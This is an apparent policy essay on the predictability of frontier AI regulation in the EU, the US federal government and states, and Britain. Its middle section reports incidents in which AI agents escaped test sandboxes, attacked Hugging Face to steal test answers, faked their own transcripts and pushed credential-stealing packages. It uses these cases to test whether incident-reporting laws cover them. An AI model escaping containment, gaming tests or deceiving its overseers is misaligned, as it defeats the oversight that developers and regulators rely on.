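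The financial case is weaker. The Commission initially estimated that the whole package would save €297 million to €433 million in administrative costs, less than one euro per person in the EU. It did not prepare a full impact assessment, saying that the amendments were technical and that there were no policy options it could meaningfully compare. But there were at least two options, a floating date and a fixed one, and legislators chose the one the Commission had not proposed.

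The consumer argument against delay is that people will encounter these systems before the protections apply. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a recruitment system in early 2027 can still use discrimination and data protection law, but the company selling the system won't yet have to meet the Act's standards for data quality or human oversight. The grace period makes this worse, because a system that enters the market in November 2027 can stay outside the rules for years if its design doesn't change. The sixteen-month delay therefore permanently exempts some systems that the original deadline would have covered. Legislators could have avoided these exemptions by postponing the start date but keeping August 2026 as the cut-off for the grace period.

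Late relief is also unfair to companies that prepared on time. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026) describes the publication as coming "at the very last minute". By then, a careful company had hired staff, written its documentation and perhaps postponed a product, while a competitor that had done nothing faced no consequences. The preparation isn't all wasted, because most of the requirements will still apply later, and some customers may prefer a supplier that already meets them. But the careful company spent the money earlier and had no finished standard to follow.

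The larger cost is what companies learn from this. Suppose a company can prepare for a deadline or wait. If it waits and the EU postpones the rules, it saves €200,000, mainly by following the finished standard instead of guessing. If it waits and the EU keeps to the date, rushed work and lost sales cost it an extra €600,000. With *p* as the chance of a postponement, waiting pays if

*p* × €200,000 > (1 − *p*) × €600,000

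which means that *p* has to be above 75%. Few companies would have put the chance that high in the summer of 2025. After the vote of 101 to 9 in March 2026, many reasonably could have.

Because the EU has already postponed a deadline, companies may expect it to postpone the next one. If enough of them don't prepare, their lack of preparation becomes an argument for another delay. The regulation directs the Commission to have the supporting measures in place "in due time" but sets no date. The EU could reduce the risk by publishing the standards well before December 2027 and deciding on any further delay at least a year before the deadline.

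The delay applies mainly to companies that sell and use AI tools, which usually lose less by waiting than frontier developers do. For about eight months, from the proposal to its publication as law, they didn't know which deadline would apply but had good reason to expect an answer soon, which is when waiting is most attractive.

### A fixed threshold and a scheduled one

Legislators could avoid some of these surprises by writing future changes into the original law. Suppose the EU had announced in 2025 that its systemic-risk threshold would stay at 10^25 FLOP until the end of 2026, then rise to 10^26 for 2027 and 2028 and to 10^27 in 2029. Each time it rose, older models below the new threshold would lose their heavier duties. The median forecasts in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* roughly indicate how many models each version would cover.

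| Date | Models above a fixed 10^25 | Scheduled threshold | Models above the scheduled threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 45 | 10^25 | 45 |
| End of 2026 | 77 | 10^25 | 77 |
| Start of 2027 | 77 | 10^26 | 24 |
| End of 2027 | 117 | 10^26 | 47 |
| End of 2028 | 165 | 10^26 | 81 |
| Start of 2029 | 165 | 10^27 | 27 |

The number of covered models more than doubles in two years under the fixed threshold. Under the schedule, it climbs to about 80, drops to about 25 and climbs again, so a regulator could plan its staffing around a fairly stable peak. The forecasts date from April 2025 and are very uncertain, with a 90% range of 45 to 148 models above 10^26 for the end of 2028. The forecast of 24 such models by the end of 2026 also looks high compared with Epoch AI's count of three in May. Smaller numbers would lower both columns but leave the pattern much the same.

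Suppose a developer decides in mid-2026 to train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and release it in early 2027. Under the schedule, it knows that the heavier duties will apply only until the threshold rises from 10^25 in January 2027. If it plans a model of 3 × 10^26 FLOP instead, it can budget for those duties until the end of 2028. Under the EU's actual law, the developer has to prepare for the heavier duties in both cases and can only guess when, or whether, the Commission will lift them.

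A schedule removes much of the pressure to raise the threshold because the increase is already in the law. A threshold that never moved would be even easier to plan around, but people would soon stop believing it would stay fixed. As more models passed it, more governments would join France and Germany in pressing for an increase, and each developer would have to guess the outcome.

The schedule's weakness is that it depends on predicting the pace of progress years ahead. A tenfold rise every two years is about 3.2-fold a year, somewhat slower than the four- to fivefold annual growth in training compute that *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* assumes from past data. If growth stopped, raising the threshold to 10^27 FLOP might exempt nearly every model from the heavier duties. Better algorithms are a more serious problem. If they cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds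 each year, a model trained with just under 10^27 FLOP in 2029 would be as capable as one that needed 81 times as much in 2025, yet still be exempt from the heavier duties.

Whether that matters depends on the threshold's purpose. If it is meant to track the most advanced models, it should rise as the frontier moves. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is no safer because larger models exist, so a threshold meant to catch every such model shouldn't rise with the frontier, and should probably fall as algorithms improve. The EU's legal test compares a model with the most advanced ones, which favours raising the threshold, though some of the harms the Act is meant to prevent don't depend on how a model ranks against others.

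Legislators could instead tie the threshold to the largest model trained so far, which would remove the need to predict growth. If the law applied to models within a factor of ten of the largest, it would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, according to the same forecasts. A developer below this threshold could plan with confidence, because the record for the largest model can only go up. The law would stop applying to a developer above it once a rival trained a much larger model, but the developer couldn't predict when that would happen and might not hear about it. The regulator would have to collect the figures and publish the threshold regularly.

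A schedule could also allow for some mistakes. The law could let the regulator cancel a planned increase with a year's notice if tests showed that the models about to lose their heavier duties were still dangerous. The Commission could keep its power to designate individual models below the threshold. A developer above the threshold would know the earliest date its heavier duties could end, and would have a year to budget for keeping them if the regulator cancelled the increase.

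## State, federal and foreign rules for the same model

A published schedule would help a developer predict one government's law, but a frontier model usually goes on sale in dozens of jurisdictions at about the same time. Developers complain that differing laws make them repeat work and may one day impose contradictory requirements. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful test of this complaint. California and the EU already had reporting rules for companies like OpenAI, and the legislatures of New York and Illinois had passed theirs.

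### One attack under four laws

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to Lawfare, its researchers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. Mission Local reports that around 1,200 agents found a message board and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face to steal the test answers. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

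OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office, but it may not have had to. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that legislators wrote the Act's definition of a "serious incident" for finished AI systems and did not adapt it when they added rules for models. The attack killed nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure, so the remaining criterion is "serious harm to property", where "property" seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice also count serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither document binds a court.

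OpenAI released one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the public on 9 July, while the incident was under way but before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. This timing makes the research exemption harder to claim for Sol than for the internal model, which OpenAI says it never intended to release. LawAI argues that once Sol brought the incident within the Act, OpenAI had to report the internal model's part in it too. OpenAI apparently took a narrower view of its duties in May, when it did not report the RubyGems incident, in which its agents flooded the library with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

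California received no report of the attack through its official channel. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. It did not count as a reportable loss of control because nobody had been hurt. Some of the agents had faked their own transcripts, which might have put the incident in the law's category for models that deceive their developers. But that category requires "materially increased catastrophic risk", and LawAI doubts that a developer can judge this with any confidence.

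New York's RAISE Act largely follows SB 53, so OpenAI probably would not have to report a similar attack in January under that law either, unless New York officials read the wording more broadly. Illinois would do slightly better from 2028, because an auditor checking whether OpenAI had followed its own framework might notice a badly run test even if the company did not have to report the incident to the state.

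| Law | Status in July 2026 | Would OpenAI have to report the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, though the Commission could not yet fine | Probably, on the Commission's reading; doubtful on the Act's wording alone |
| California SB 53 | In force | No, according to state officials |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts in January 2027 | Probably not, since it resembles SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Starts in January 2027 | Probably not, for the same reason |
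| Federal FRONTIER Act | A bill | Yes, if a model involved took more than 10^26 FLOP to train |

The deadlines differ, but they do not conflict. Suppose every law had covered the attack and OpenAI had realised on 16 July that the agents were its own. New York's 72 hours would have ended on 19 July, the EU Code's five days on 21 July and California's fifteen days on 31 July. OpenAI would have met all three deadlines if it had reported the attack to all three authorities by 19 July.

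### What the patchwork costs

No law in this case forbade anything that another required. The main duties overlap enough that a developer can write one safety framework to the strictest specification and use it everywhere, with a few additions for the EU's wider list of harms. SB 53 lets California accept incident reports made under an equivalent or stricter federal rule, if the state designates that rule. For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, reporting the same incident several times is a minor burden.

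The uncertainty is a better reason to complain. Suppose ten state legislatures are seriously interested in frontier AI, and each has a 5% chance in a given year of passing a rule that would force a developer to redesign its safety work. If the ten act independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

If only Congress could pass such rules, the developer might face a 5% risk. The actual risk from the states is probably below 40%, because legislators copy each other and have so far copied the modest bills. CSIS lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that resemble the California and New York laws. A company planning several years ahead still has to consider the strictest state as well as the average one.

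When states revise their laws to learn from mistakes, they also add to the patchwork. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, though in 2024 it had told Wiener that only federal rules could provide clarity. According to Fortune (2026), it wanted the law to require monitoring for serious incidents while models are still being trained or evaluated, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. The request came about a month after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. KQED reports that a day before taking responsibility, the company disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

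California's governor has since ordered officials to recommend a better definition of a reportable incident. LawAI wants the state to list observable events that developers must report whether or not anyone is hurt, such as a model getting around its developer's controls. It also wants the state to require reports of incidents involving any of a developer's general-purpose models, because outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's internal model was above the 10^26 threshold. These changes would make California's law more useful and easier to follow, but also different from New York's.

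### Attempts to remove the state laws

Congress could end the patchwork of state AI laws by preempting them, but its first serious attempt would have put nothing in their place. In 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to President Trump's main tax and spending bill. The Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove it. Opposition to preemption was weaker than that margin suggests, because a compromise had collapsed and even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, voted for removal. Another attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed that December.

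The president then acted alone, issuing an executive order in December 2025. According to CSIS, the order created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 took effect on schedule a few weeks later. To block a state law, the task force has to persuade a court that the law breaks the Constitution or conflicts with a federal one.

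The federal government could find it difficult to overturn SB 53 in court. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers anywhere must house pigs if they want to sell the pork there, which weakens the common argument that California is regulating business in other states. A free speech argument looks more promising. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report on how they moderate certain kinds of content. SB 53 also makes companies publish their policies, though on a more technical subject. Until a court decides, developers have to comply with SB 53 even though the federal government may challenge it.

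In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its recommendations for a national AI law, in a document CSIS calls lean. One of its seven parts was a light federal framework that would displace "cumbersome" state laws. These were only recommendations, so the states' powers did not change.

In June, Obernolte, the Republican who later introduced the FRONTIER Act, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a more detailed proposal, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have overridden for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but left states free to regulate how people use them. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The draft would also have ended a California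 requirement to publish summaries of training data, which has little to do with catastrophes.

Safety groups objected to the preemption. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called it a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but argued that a national standard should protect people at least as much as the state laws it replaces. LawAI opposed passing the draft as it stood, though it thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

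### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the July FRONTIER Act took the frontier provisions from the draft and reworked them. The act divides developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
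| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

The federal bill's spending test largely solves the problem of well-funded start-ups escaping SB 53's fuller duties because they have little revenue. A company that spent enough would count as large even if its sales were only about $17 million a year. The bill also treats any loss of control, and any theft of a frontier model's weights, as a critical incident even if nobody is hurt. It does not define "loss of control", so a developer could still be unsure whether a brief or harmless escape counts.

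A verifier would report at least every six months, and the Commerce Department could ask for an extra assessment after an accident. The verifier would lose its licence if a model it had assessed proved inadequately protected, unless it had found the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. But victims of a disaster could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This protection may be necessary, since few small firms could insure themselves against a catastrophe, but it leaves the loss of the licence as the main penalty for a careless verifier.

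King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers the FRONTIER Act the most promising proposal so far because it leaves technical standards to the verifiers, so the standards can change as knowledge improves. This flexibility also makes the law harder to predict, since a very large developer would have to satisfy both the Commerce Department's minimum requirements and its own verifier's methods, and both could change every year.

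### What the FRONTIER Act would leave to the states

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause covers outside audits, incident reports and disclosures about catastrophic risk. Unlike the preemption in the June draft, it does not expire. States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, such as negligence law, protect children, and regulate how people use AI.

The clause bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. According to the Office of Representative Trahan, it targets SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. But California could argue that SB 53's duties are not new because they have been in force since January 2026. A court would probably consider the purpose of the whole bill and reject that argument, but the wording could still lead to a lawsuit, which deleting "new" would prevent.

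The timing is a bigger problem. The bill doesn't delay preemption, so it would presumably begin the day the president signed, while most of the federal duties would start later. If that day were 1 July 2027, the Commerce Department would have until 28 December to set up a system for incident reports, and developers would have until July 2028 to publish their federal frameworks. For up to six months, there might be no American law requiring a developer to report an escape like OpenAI's. Congress could easily fix this by letting each state duty continue until its federal replacement starts.

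Preemption would also bar states from requiring incident reports about any AI model, while the federal reporting duty would cover only frontier models. If a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, below the frontier threshold, hacked a company, its developer might have no duty to tell any government agency unless a general law, such as one on data breaches, required it. More models would fall into this gap each time the Commerce Department raised the threshold.

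The bill does not directly address stricter state laws, such as a ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model or a duty to be able to shut a model down, because these are not rules about disclosure, audits or incident reports. New York's legislature passed such a ban in 2025, before the governor negotiated it away. A court might decide that these laws obstruct the federal system, but the bill does not clearly rule them out. It could therefore displace three fairly similar transparency laws and still leave developers facing the kind of state law they feared most in 2024.

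### The bill's chances after the elections

The bill is still in committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September. Once the bill lapses in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill could have a better chance of passing in the next Congress. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it, so it could survive the change of majority. But Democrats will control both chambers, and many of their allies dislike preemption, so they may ask for stronger duties or a narrower preemption clause. President Trump could veto the resulting bill.

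The alternatives include the broader June draft, which has the same leading sponsors and could return, and separate blueprints for a federal law from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and ARI. A developer could reasonably expect from these proposals that any federal law would require a published framework, but could learn much less about preemption, where the proposals are most likely to differ.

### One rule, many rules or a minimum

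The first argument for one national rule is that developers do not train a separate model for each state, so the strictest large state can set the rule for everyone, including people who cannot vote there. Many of the dangers are also national. OpenAI's June blueprint lists cyber offence and biological misuse among them, and only the federal government has the classified intelligence needed to judge some of these threats. A single regulator could also hire specialists that fifty states would otherwise compete for.

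CSIS argues that states are useful testing grounds. Legislators tried shutdown requirements, outside evaluations and different thresholds, and Congress can now see which ones attracted enough support to pass. That is good evidence about politics but weaker evidence about safety, because California and New York adopted nearly the same law and catastrophes are too rare for either state to learn much from counting them. The OpenAI incident gave legislators more useful evidence by showing that California's reporting rule misses a serious escape. Illinois's audits could be similarly informative from 2028, but early federal preemption would prevent them.

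A third option is a federal minimum that states may exceed. It would protect people in states without a law and let California correct its mistakes without waiting for Congress. But it would do little to reduce uncertainty. In Bernanke's model of investment, firms wait because of how bad the bad outcome could be, and a federal minimum would not limit how strict state laws could become.

American car pollution law offers a compromise. The Clean Air Act allows California to seek permission for stricter standards than the federal ones, and other states may then adopt California's standards but not write their own. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of rules. A similar law for frontier AI would leave one state free to experiment without subjecting developers to different rules in every state. It would give California a great deal of power, though most of the leading American developers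 are already based there.

Carson and Steinhauser are right that preemption should depend on what replaces the state laws. The 2025 moratorium included almost nothing to replace them. The FRONTIER Act would replace them with mostly stricter duties, so the case against it is weaker and concerns gaps in the Act more than preemption itself. A permanent ban on state action is still a large concession in return for a federal agency that does not exist yet. A clause that displaced each state duty only after the equivalent federal duty was working would give developers nearly the same certainty.

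### Federal action without a frontier law

The US federal government, which has no frontier AI statute, made the most abrupt intervention of 2026. On 12 June, ten days after President Trump had chosen voluntary testing, officials issued the export directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Anthropic could not have predicted this from any published compute threshold or test result. In August ARI (2026) wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI campaigns for regulation and has a reason to stress the point, but developers usually make much the same complaint about states.

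As CSIS describes it, the directive depended on citizenship, so a supplier would have had to find out the nationality of everyone using its models, which few software companies do. A similar directive could also create a real conflict of laws, which nothing in the three state laws does. Since August the Commission has been able to demand access to models on the EU market to evaluate them. If such a directive covered one of those models, the developer could not let most European officials use it without breaking American law.

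The FRONTIER Act would make federal emergency intervention more predictable. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Secretary would have to explain each order and say what would end it, and a developer could get a hearing within weeks. A court could block officials who ignored this procedure.

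The protection has limits. A developer could not normally challenge a provisional order in court during its 45 days, a quarter of the time a model might spend at the frontier. The Secretary could also renew a final order repeatedly. And officials could avoid the procedure by giving another reason for acting, such as ordinary export policy or competition with China. The bill would therefore have stopped the June directive only if a court decided that fear of an imminent catastrophe was a substantial part of the reason for it.

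The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is also investigating frontier developers. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency had confirmed subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

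The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. Deception is more predictable, because a company can compare what it does with what it has told the public. Unfairness is a broad standard that requires weighing injury to consumers against benefits, and nobody knows how the FTC would apply it to an AI agent that escaped during a test and harmed another business. FTC settlements often last twenty years, and one could bind a developer to detailed safety rules that no legislature had debated and that applied to none of its competitors.

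The White House Accord of September looks like the lightest of these interventions, since companies face no legal penalty for breaking their promises of internal controls and outside audits. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, and the next president could drop it. Although the Accord will not lead directly to a fine, companies cannot predict what the government will ask for next or what would happen if they refused.

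The Accord may also have more legal force than its description as "morally binding" suggests. The FTC has often pursued companies for breaking published privacy promises, and it could try the same approach with a company that announced an independent audit and did not carry one out. SB 53 also makes a developer's safety promises enforceable, but developers can know this in advance, and the fine for each violation is capped.

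These interventions are hard to predict for different reasons. Anthropic could not have known when the export directive would come or what would trigger it. The FTC's inquiry has a known legal basis, but its result is uncertain. The Accord's demands are mild but have no settled end. A frontier statute would not remove the older powers behind these interventions unless Congress expressly limited them, as the FRONTIER Act does in one narrow area. The absence of an AI law has therefore been a poor guide to what American developers should expect, though it has spared them much routine paperwork.

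### Prospects for recognition between the US and the EU

Mutual recognition would let a developer satisfy one government by complying with another's rules. Full recognition is unlikely soon. The EU's list of harms is longer, so an American certificate would cover only part of what the Commission has to check. The EU also has no counterpart with similar duties in the US federal government. It could cooperate informally with California, but American states have little power to make binding agreements with foreign governments.

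Recognising each other's checks is more realistic for the EU and the US than recognising each other's laws. They already do this for medicines, where each relies on the other's inspections of drug factories but keeps its own rules on which drugs to approve. For frontier AI, the Commission could accept an American verifier's findings on biological or cyber risk and ask separately about manipulation. The FRONTIER Act would help by creating licensed verifiers and a federal official for the Commission to deal with. It would also require safety frameworks to draw on widely accepted international practices, making it easier for a developer to use one document in both the EU and the US.

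Regulators could start sharing incident reports sooner. LawAI points out that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets European regulators pass information to foreign regulators once they have a confidentiality arrangement. Under such an arrangement, an American official could have learned about the Hugging Face attack from Brussels, even though California had no right to a report. OpenAI has called for common global standards on reporting, and a shared form would save companies work without requiring either side to change its law. But developers might report less candidly if they thought the FTC would see anything they told the AI Office. To address this, the two governments could agree that regulators may use a shared report to prevent further accidents, but not as the only evidence for a fine.

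Klaassen, Klonick and Smith think the new Congress could bring closer ties to Europe. But the administration will still conduct foreign policy, and it has spent two years objecting to rules much lighter than the EU's. The European Commission may soon open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. For the next year or two, developers should probably expect shared forms and occasional exchanges between regulators, and plan to comply with each law separately.

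## Britain's choice to consult and wait

Britain has no frontier AI law, while a developer that sells the same model in California and Germany has to follow two different ones. Ministers have said since 2023 that a British law might come, but Conservative and Labour governments have both put off the decision. At first they argued that nobody understood the risks well enough to legislate. Lately they have worried mainly that a law would lead developers to keep their best models out of the country.

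### Five principles and a test for legislating

In March 2023 the Conservative government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It proposed that existing regulators apply five principles in their own fields, with no new law or AI regulator. *Governance of AI*, a report by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, lists the principles as safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to challenge a decision and have it put right.

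Under this method, the medicines regulator decides what transparency means for software that reads scans, and the financial regulator decides what fairness means for software that approves loans. A hospital or bank deals with officials who already know its business, and Parliament doesn't have to define AI. But no regulator is responsible for the frontier model on which such software is built.

The government consulted on the white paper until June 2023. It asked whether the principles covered the right risks, how to divide responsibility between developers and the companies that use their models, and whether regulators should have a legal duty to take the principles into account. It received more than 400 written responses. Over half of those who answered the question about a legal duty thought it would clarify and strengthen the regulators' role, but the government decided not to introduce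 one for the time being.

The government's formal response, in February 2024, covered frontier models in much more detail. The government accepted that every country would eventually have to legislate, but thought that rules made too early could miss the real risks and soon go out of date. It would consider binding duties for developers only if existing safeguards were inadequate and ministers had a targeted remedy. Ministers would also have to doubt that every developer would keep its voluntary commitments, find that existing legal powers could not deal with the risk, and be confident that a law would not unduly dampen innovation and competition. Companies could learn from this what would have to change before Britain legislated, but not when, because every condition depends on a minister's judgement.

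MPs were less patient than the government. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reports that the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, ending an inquiry in May 2024 that began in October 2022, advised the next government to be ready to fill any gaps in regulators' powers. Gaps remained more than two years later. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls the legal landscape "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some of the harms, but no single body coordinates their work.

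### Labour's promise of binding rules

Labour won the July 2024 election with a manifesto that promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech two weeks later, which set out the new government's plans for legislation, the government said it would look for the right way to do this but did not announce an AI bill.

That November Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said a law would come in 2025. It would make developers' voluntary testing commitments binding and give AISI more independence from ministers. The government planned to consult first but did not publish the consultation. In June 2025 the Guardian reported that Kyle now wanted a broader bill that would also deal with copyright, and that it would have to wait for the next session of Parliament. That session opened in May 2026 without such a bill.

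Ministers repeatedly delayed the law because copyright had become a bitter dispute between AI companies and the creative industries, and because the new American administration disliked foreign rules for American technology companies. For about two years the law always seemed roughly a year away, which is close to the worst case in the economics of waiting. Breese (2026) found in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that ministers were still struggling in October to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

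### Sandboxes for companies that use AI

The government moved faster on relaxing rules. In October 2025 it proposed an AI Growth Lab, a set of regulatory sandboxes. A sandbox lets a company test a product under supervision while the government suspends or changes some of the usual rules. The proposal mentioned healthcare, transport, professional services and manufacturing, and the government asked for evidence on it until January 2026. Ministers can't normally set aside an Act of Parliament alone, so these sandboxes need new powers. The Regulating for Growth Bill, announced in the King's Speech of May 2026, is meant to help provide them.

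A sandbox is a good way to find out whether an old rule still makes sense. Suppose a law requires a professional to read every page of a planning application, and a company thinks its software could safely do most of the reading. A supervised trial would give the government evidence that a consultation could not, and the company would know exactly which rules applied during the trial.

The company would know less about what would happen after the trial. If its software took four years to pay for itself and the trial lasted two, investing would make sense only if it expected Parliament to change the rule permanently. A sandbox with a published test for success and a promised date for a decision would be worth more to investors than one that simply ended.

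The Growth Lab also does almost nothing to settle what duties developers of the most powerful models will face under Labour's 2024 manifesto promise, because it concerns companies that use AI in regulated industries. A hospital could complete a successful trial without learning what Britain would one day require of the company that made the model.

### What AISI can't compel

AISI, which employs more than 100 technical specialists, has been the government's main substitute for a frontier law. Leading developers agreed to government testing at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. But in 2024 the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that the institute had been unable to test some models before release, Rowe reports in *MPs on AI*. The MPs wanted the government to name the developers that had refused. They also complained that the institute revealed too little about its results,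 according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. The institute had said that it would not certify any system as safe.

Access has improved since then, but it still seems insecure. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament, the minister for AI said that the government had spent several weeks working with developers and the American government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release (Narayan, 2026). It had succeeded, and AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon among others.

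The results are valuable, and few governments have such well-informed advice. AISI recently found that two OpenAI systems could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). On 29 November, AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. Burnham read part of the letter to MPs the next day (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

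But AISI can only advise. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release or disclosure of incidents, or oblige a company to act when its own safety assessment differs from the public one. Suppose AISI found that a new model gave a novice real help with a dangerous pathogen, and the developer disagreed and released it. AISI could warn ministers, but they have no power designed to stop the release. It could warn the public, but the developer might then refuse to share its next model. That gives AISI some reason to soften its criticism, however independent its scientists are.

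### The committee's ten gaps

*Guardrails for growth*, which the committee published on 18 November, identifies ten gaps in the British framework. Other governments have at least tried to fill most of them.

| Gap in Britain | Closest answer elsewhere |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm or risk | The EU Code makes developers set measurable limits, which the Commission can challenge |
| No legal power to get access to models | The Commission has had one since August 2026 |
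| No independent check on safety claims | Illinois requires annual audits from 2028 |
| Weak controls on training, containment and internal use | SB 53 makes developers describe how they manage internal use; the EU's reach is disputed |
| No safety evidence required before release | SB 53 requires a published report by the day of release |
| No compulsory incident reports | The EU and California require them, with different definitions |
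| No power to restrict or halt a model | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall one |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | No law aimed specifically at this; SB 1047 would have barred releases with an unreasonable risk |
| Inadequate liability and redress | California relies on ordinary negligence law |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | SB 53 protects employees who handle catastrophic risk |

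Britain could therefore borrow much of a frontier law from places that have already tried one. It could also avoid some of their mistakes, for instance by requiring developers to report an escape like OpenAI's even when nobody is hurt. Open-weight models would be harder to regulate, because a British ban on selling one would do little about the copies people had already downloaded. The committee is particularly worried about Chinese developers, whose models are cheap and easy to adopt.

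The committee thinks Britain may need to combine five approaches: targeted laws for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm, and an international convention on AI safety. It also wants the government to publish a strategy explaining how old and new laws would fit together.

A general duty to prevent harm would protect people against dangers that nobody had listed, but developers would have to guess what it required, as they would have under SB 1047's duty of reasonable care. Parliament could reduce the guesswork by also passing targeted laws and letting developers use compliance with them as evidence that they had met the general duty, much as the EU does with its Code.

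The committee argues that trust supports growth, much as MPs did in 2024, but adds that escaped agents have damaged that trust. It also hopes that Britain could export AI assurance, the business of testing and checking AI for others. That is plausible, because AISI has a strong reputation and a compulsory audit would create demand at home. But an assurance industry would need customers abroad who accepted its findings, and Illinois and Brussels may well prefer their own lists of approved auditors.

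A frontier law would affect a hospital's trust in AI less than the committee suggests. A hospital choosing a diagnostic tool worries mostly about wrong diagnoses and who pays for them, so of the ten gaps, liability probably affects its decision most. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that large AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to find the faults. A law that moved some of this liability back to developers could encourage adoption directly. Incident reports and controls on training may be just as necessary, but the better argument for them is that they could prevent disasters.

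### The AI clause in the cyber bill

Parliament may give ministers some power over frontier developers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly updates the security rules for essential services such as energy and drinking water. The bill extends those rules to data centres and other companies that provide relevant services in the UK, wherever they are established, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. It began in the previous session, and Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) notes that the King's Speech confirmed it would carry over into this one.

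On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how to strengthen the bill against AI cyberattacks and loss of control, perhaps by having organisations report near misses. The government tabled its amendment a week later. Smith describes the powers as very broad. The government could carry out its own inspections and tests, require developers to test their models, and impose sanctions on those that refused. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* gives a purpose that sounds narrower, which is to understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Both descriptions could be accurate, since ministers may intend to use a broad power sparingly, but a cautious developer has to plan for what the power allows.

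According to an earlier UK government factsheet, regulators will be able to designate the most important suppliers to essential and digital services as "critical suppliers" and apply security requirements to them. Smith argues that a model's developer could become such a supplier if an energy company or a data centre used the model. On that reading, coverage would depend on who uses the model, so the rules might cover a small model that helped run the electricity grid but not a much more powerful one used only to write poems and homework.

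This fits the bill's purpose, because the failure of the small model could cut off the power. But it is a poor way to identify frontier developers, and companies would find it hard to predict when it applies. A developer can add up its training compute but may not know that an energy company has downloaded its open-weight model. With designation, a developer would at least know when the duties applied, if the regulator had to notify it first.

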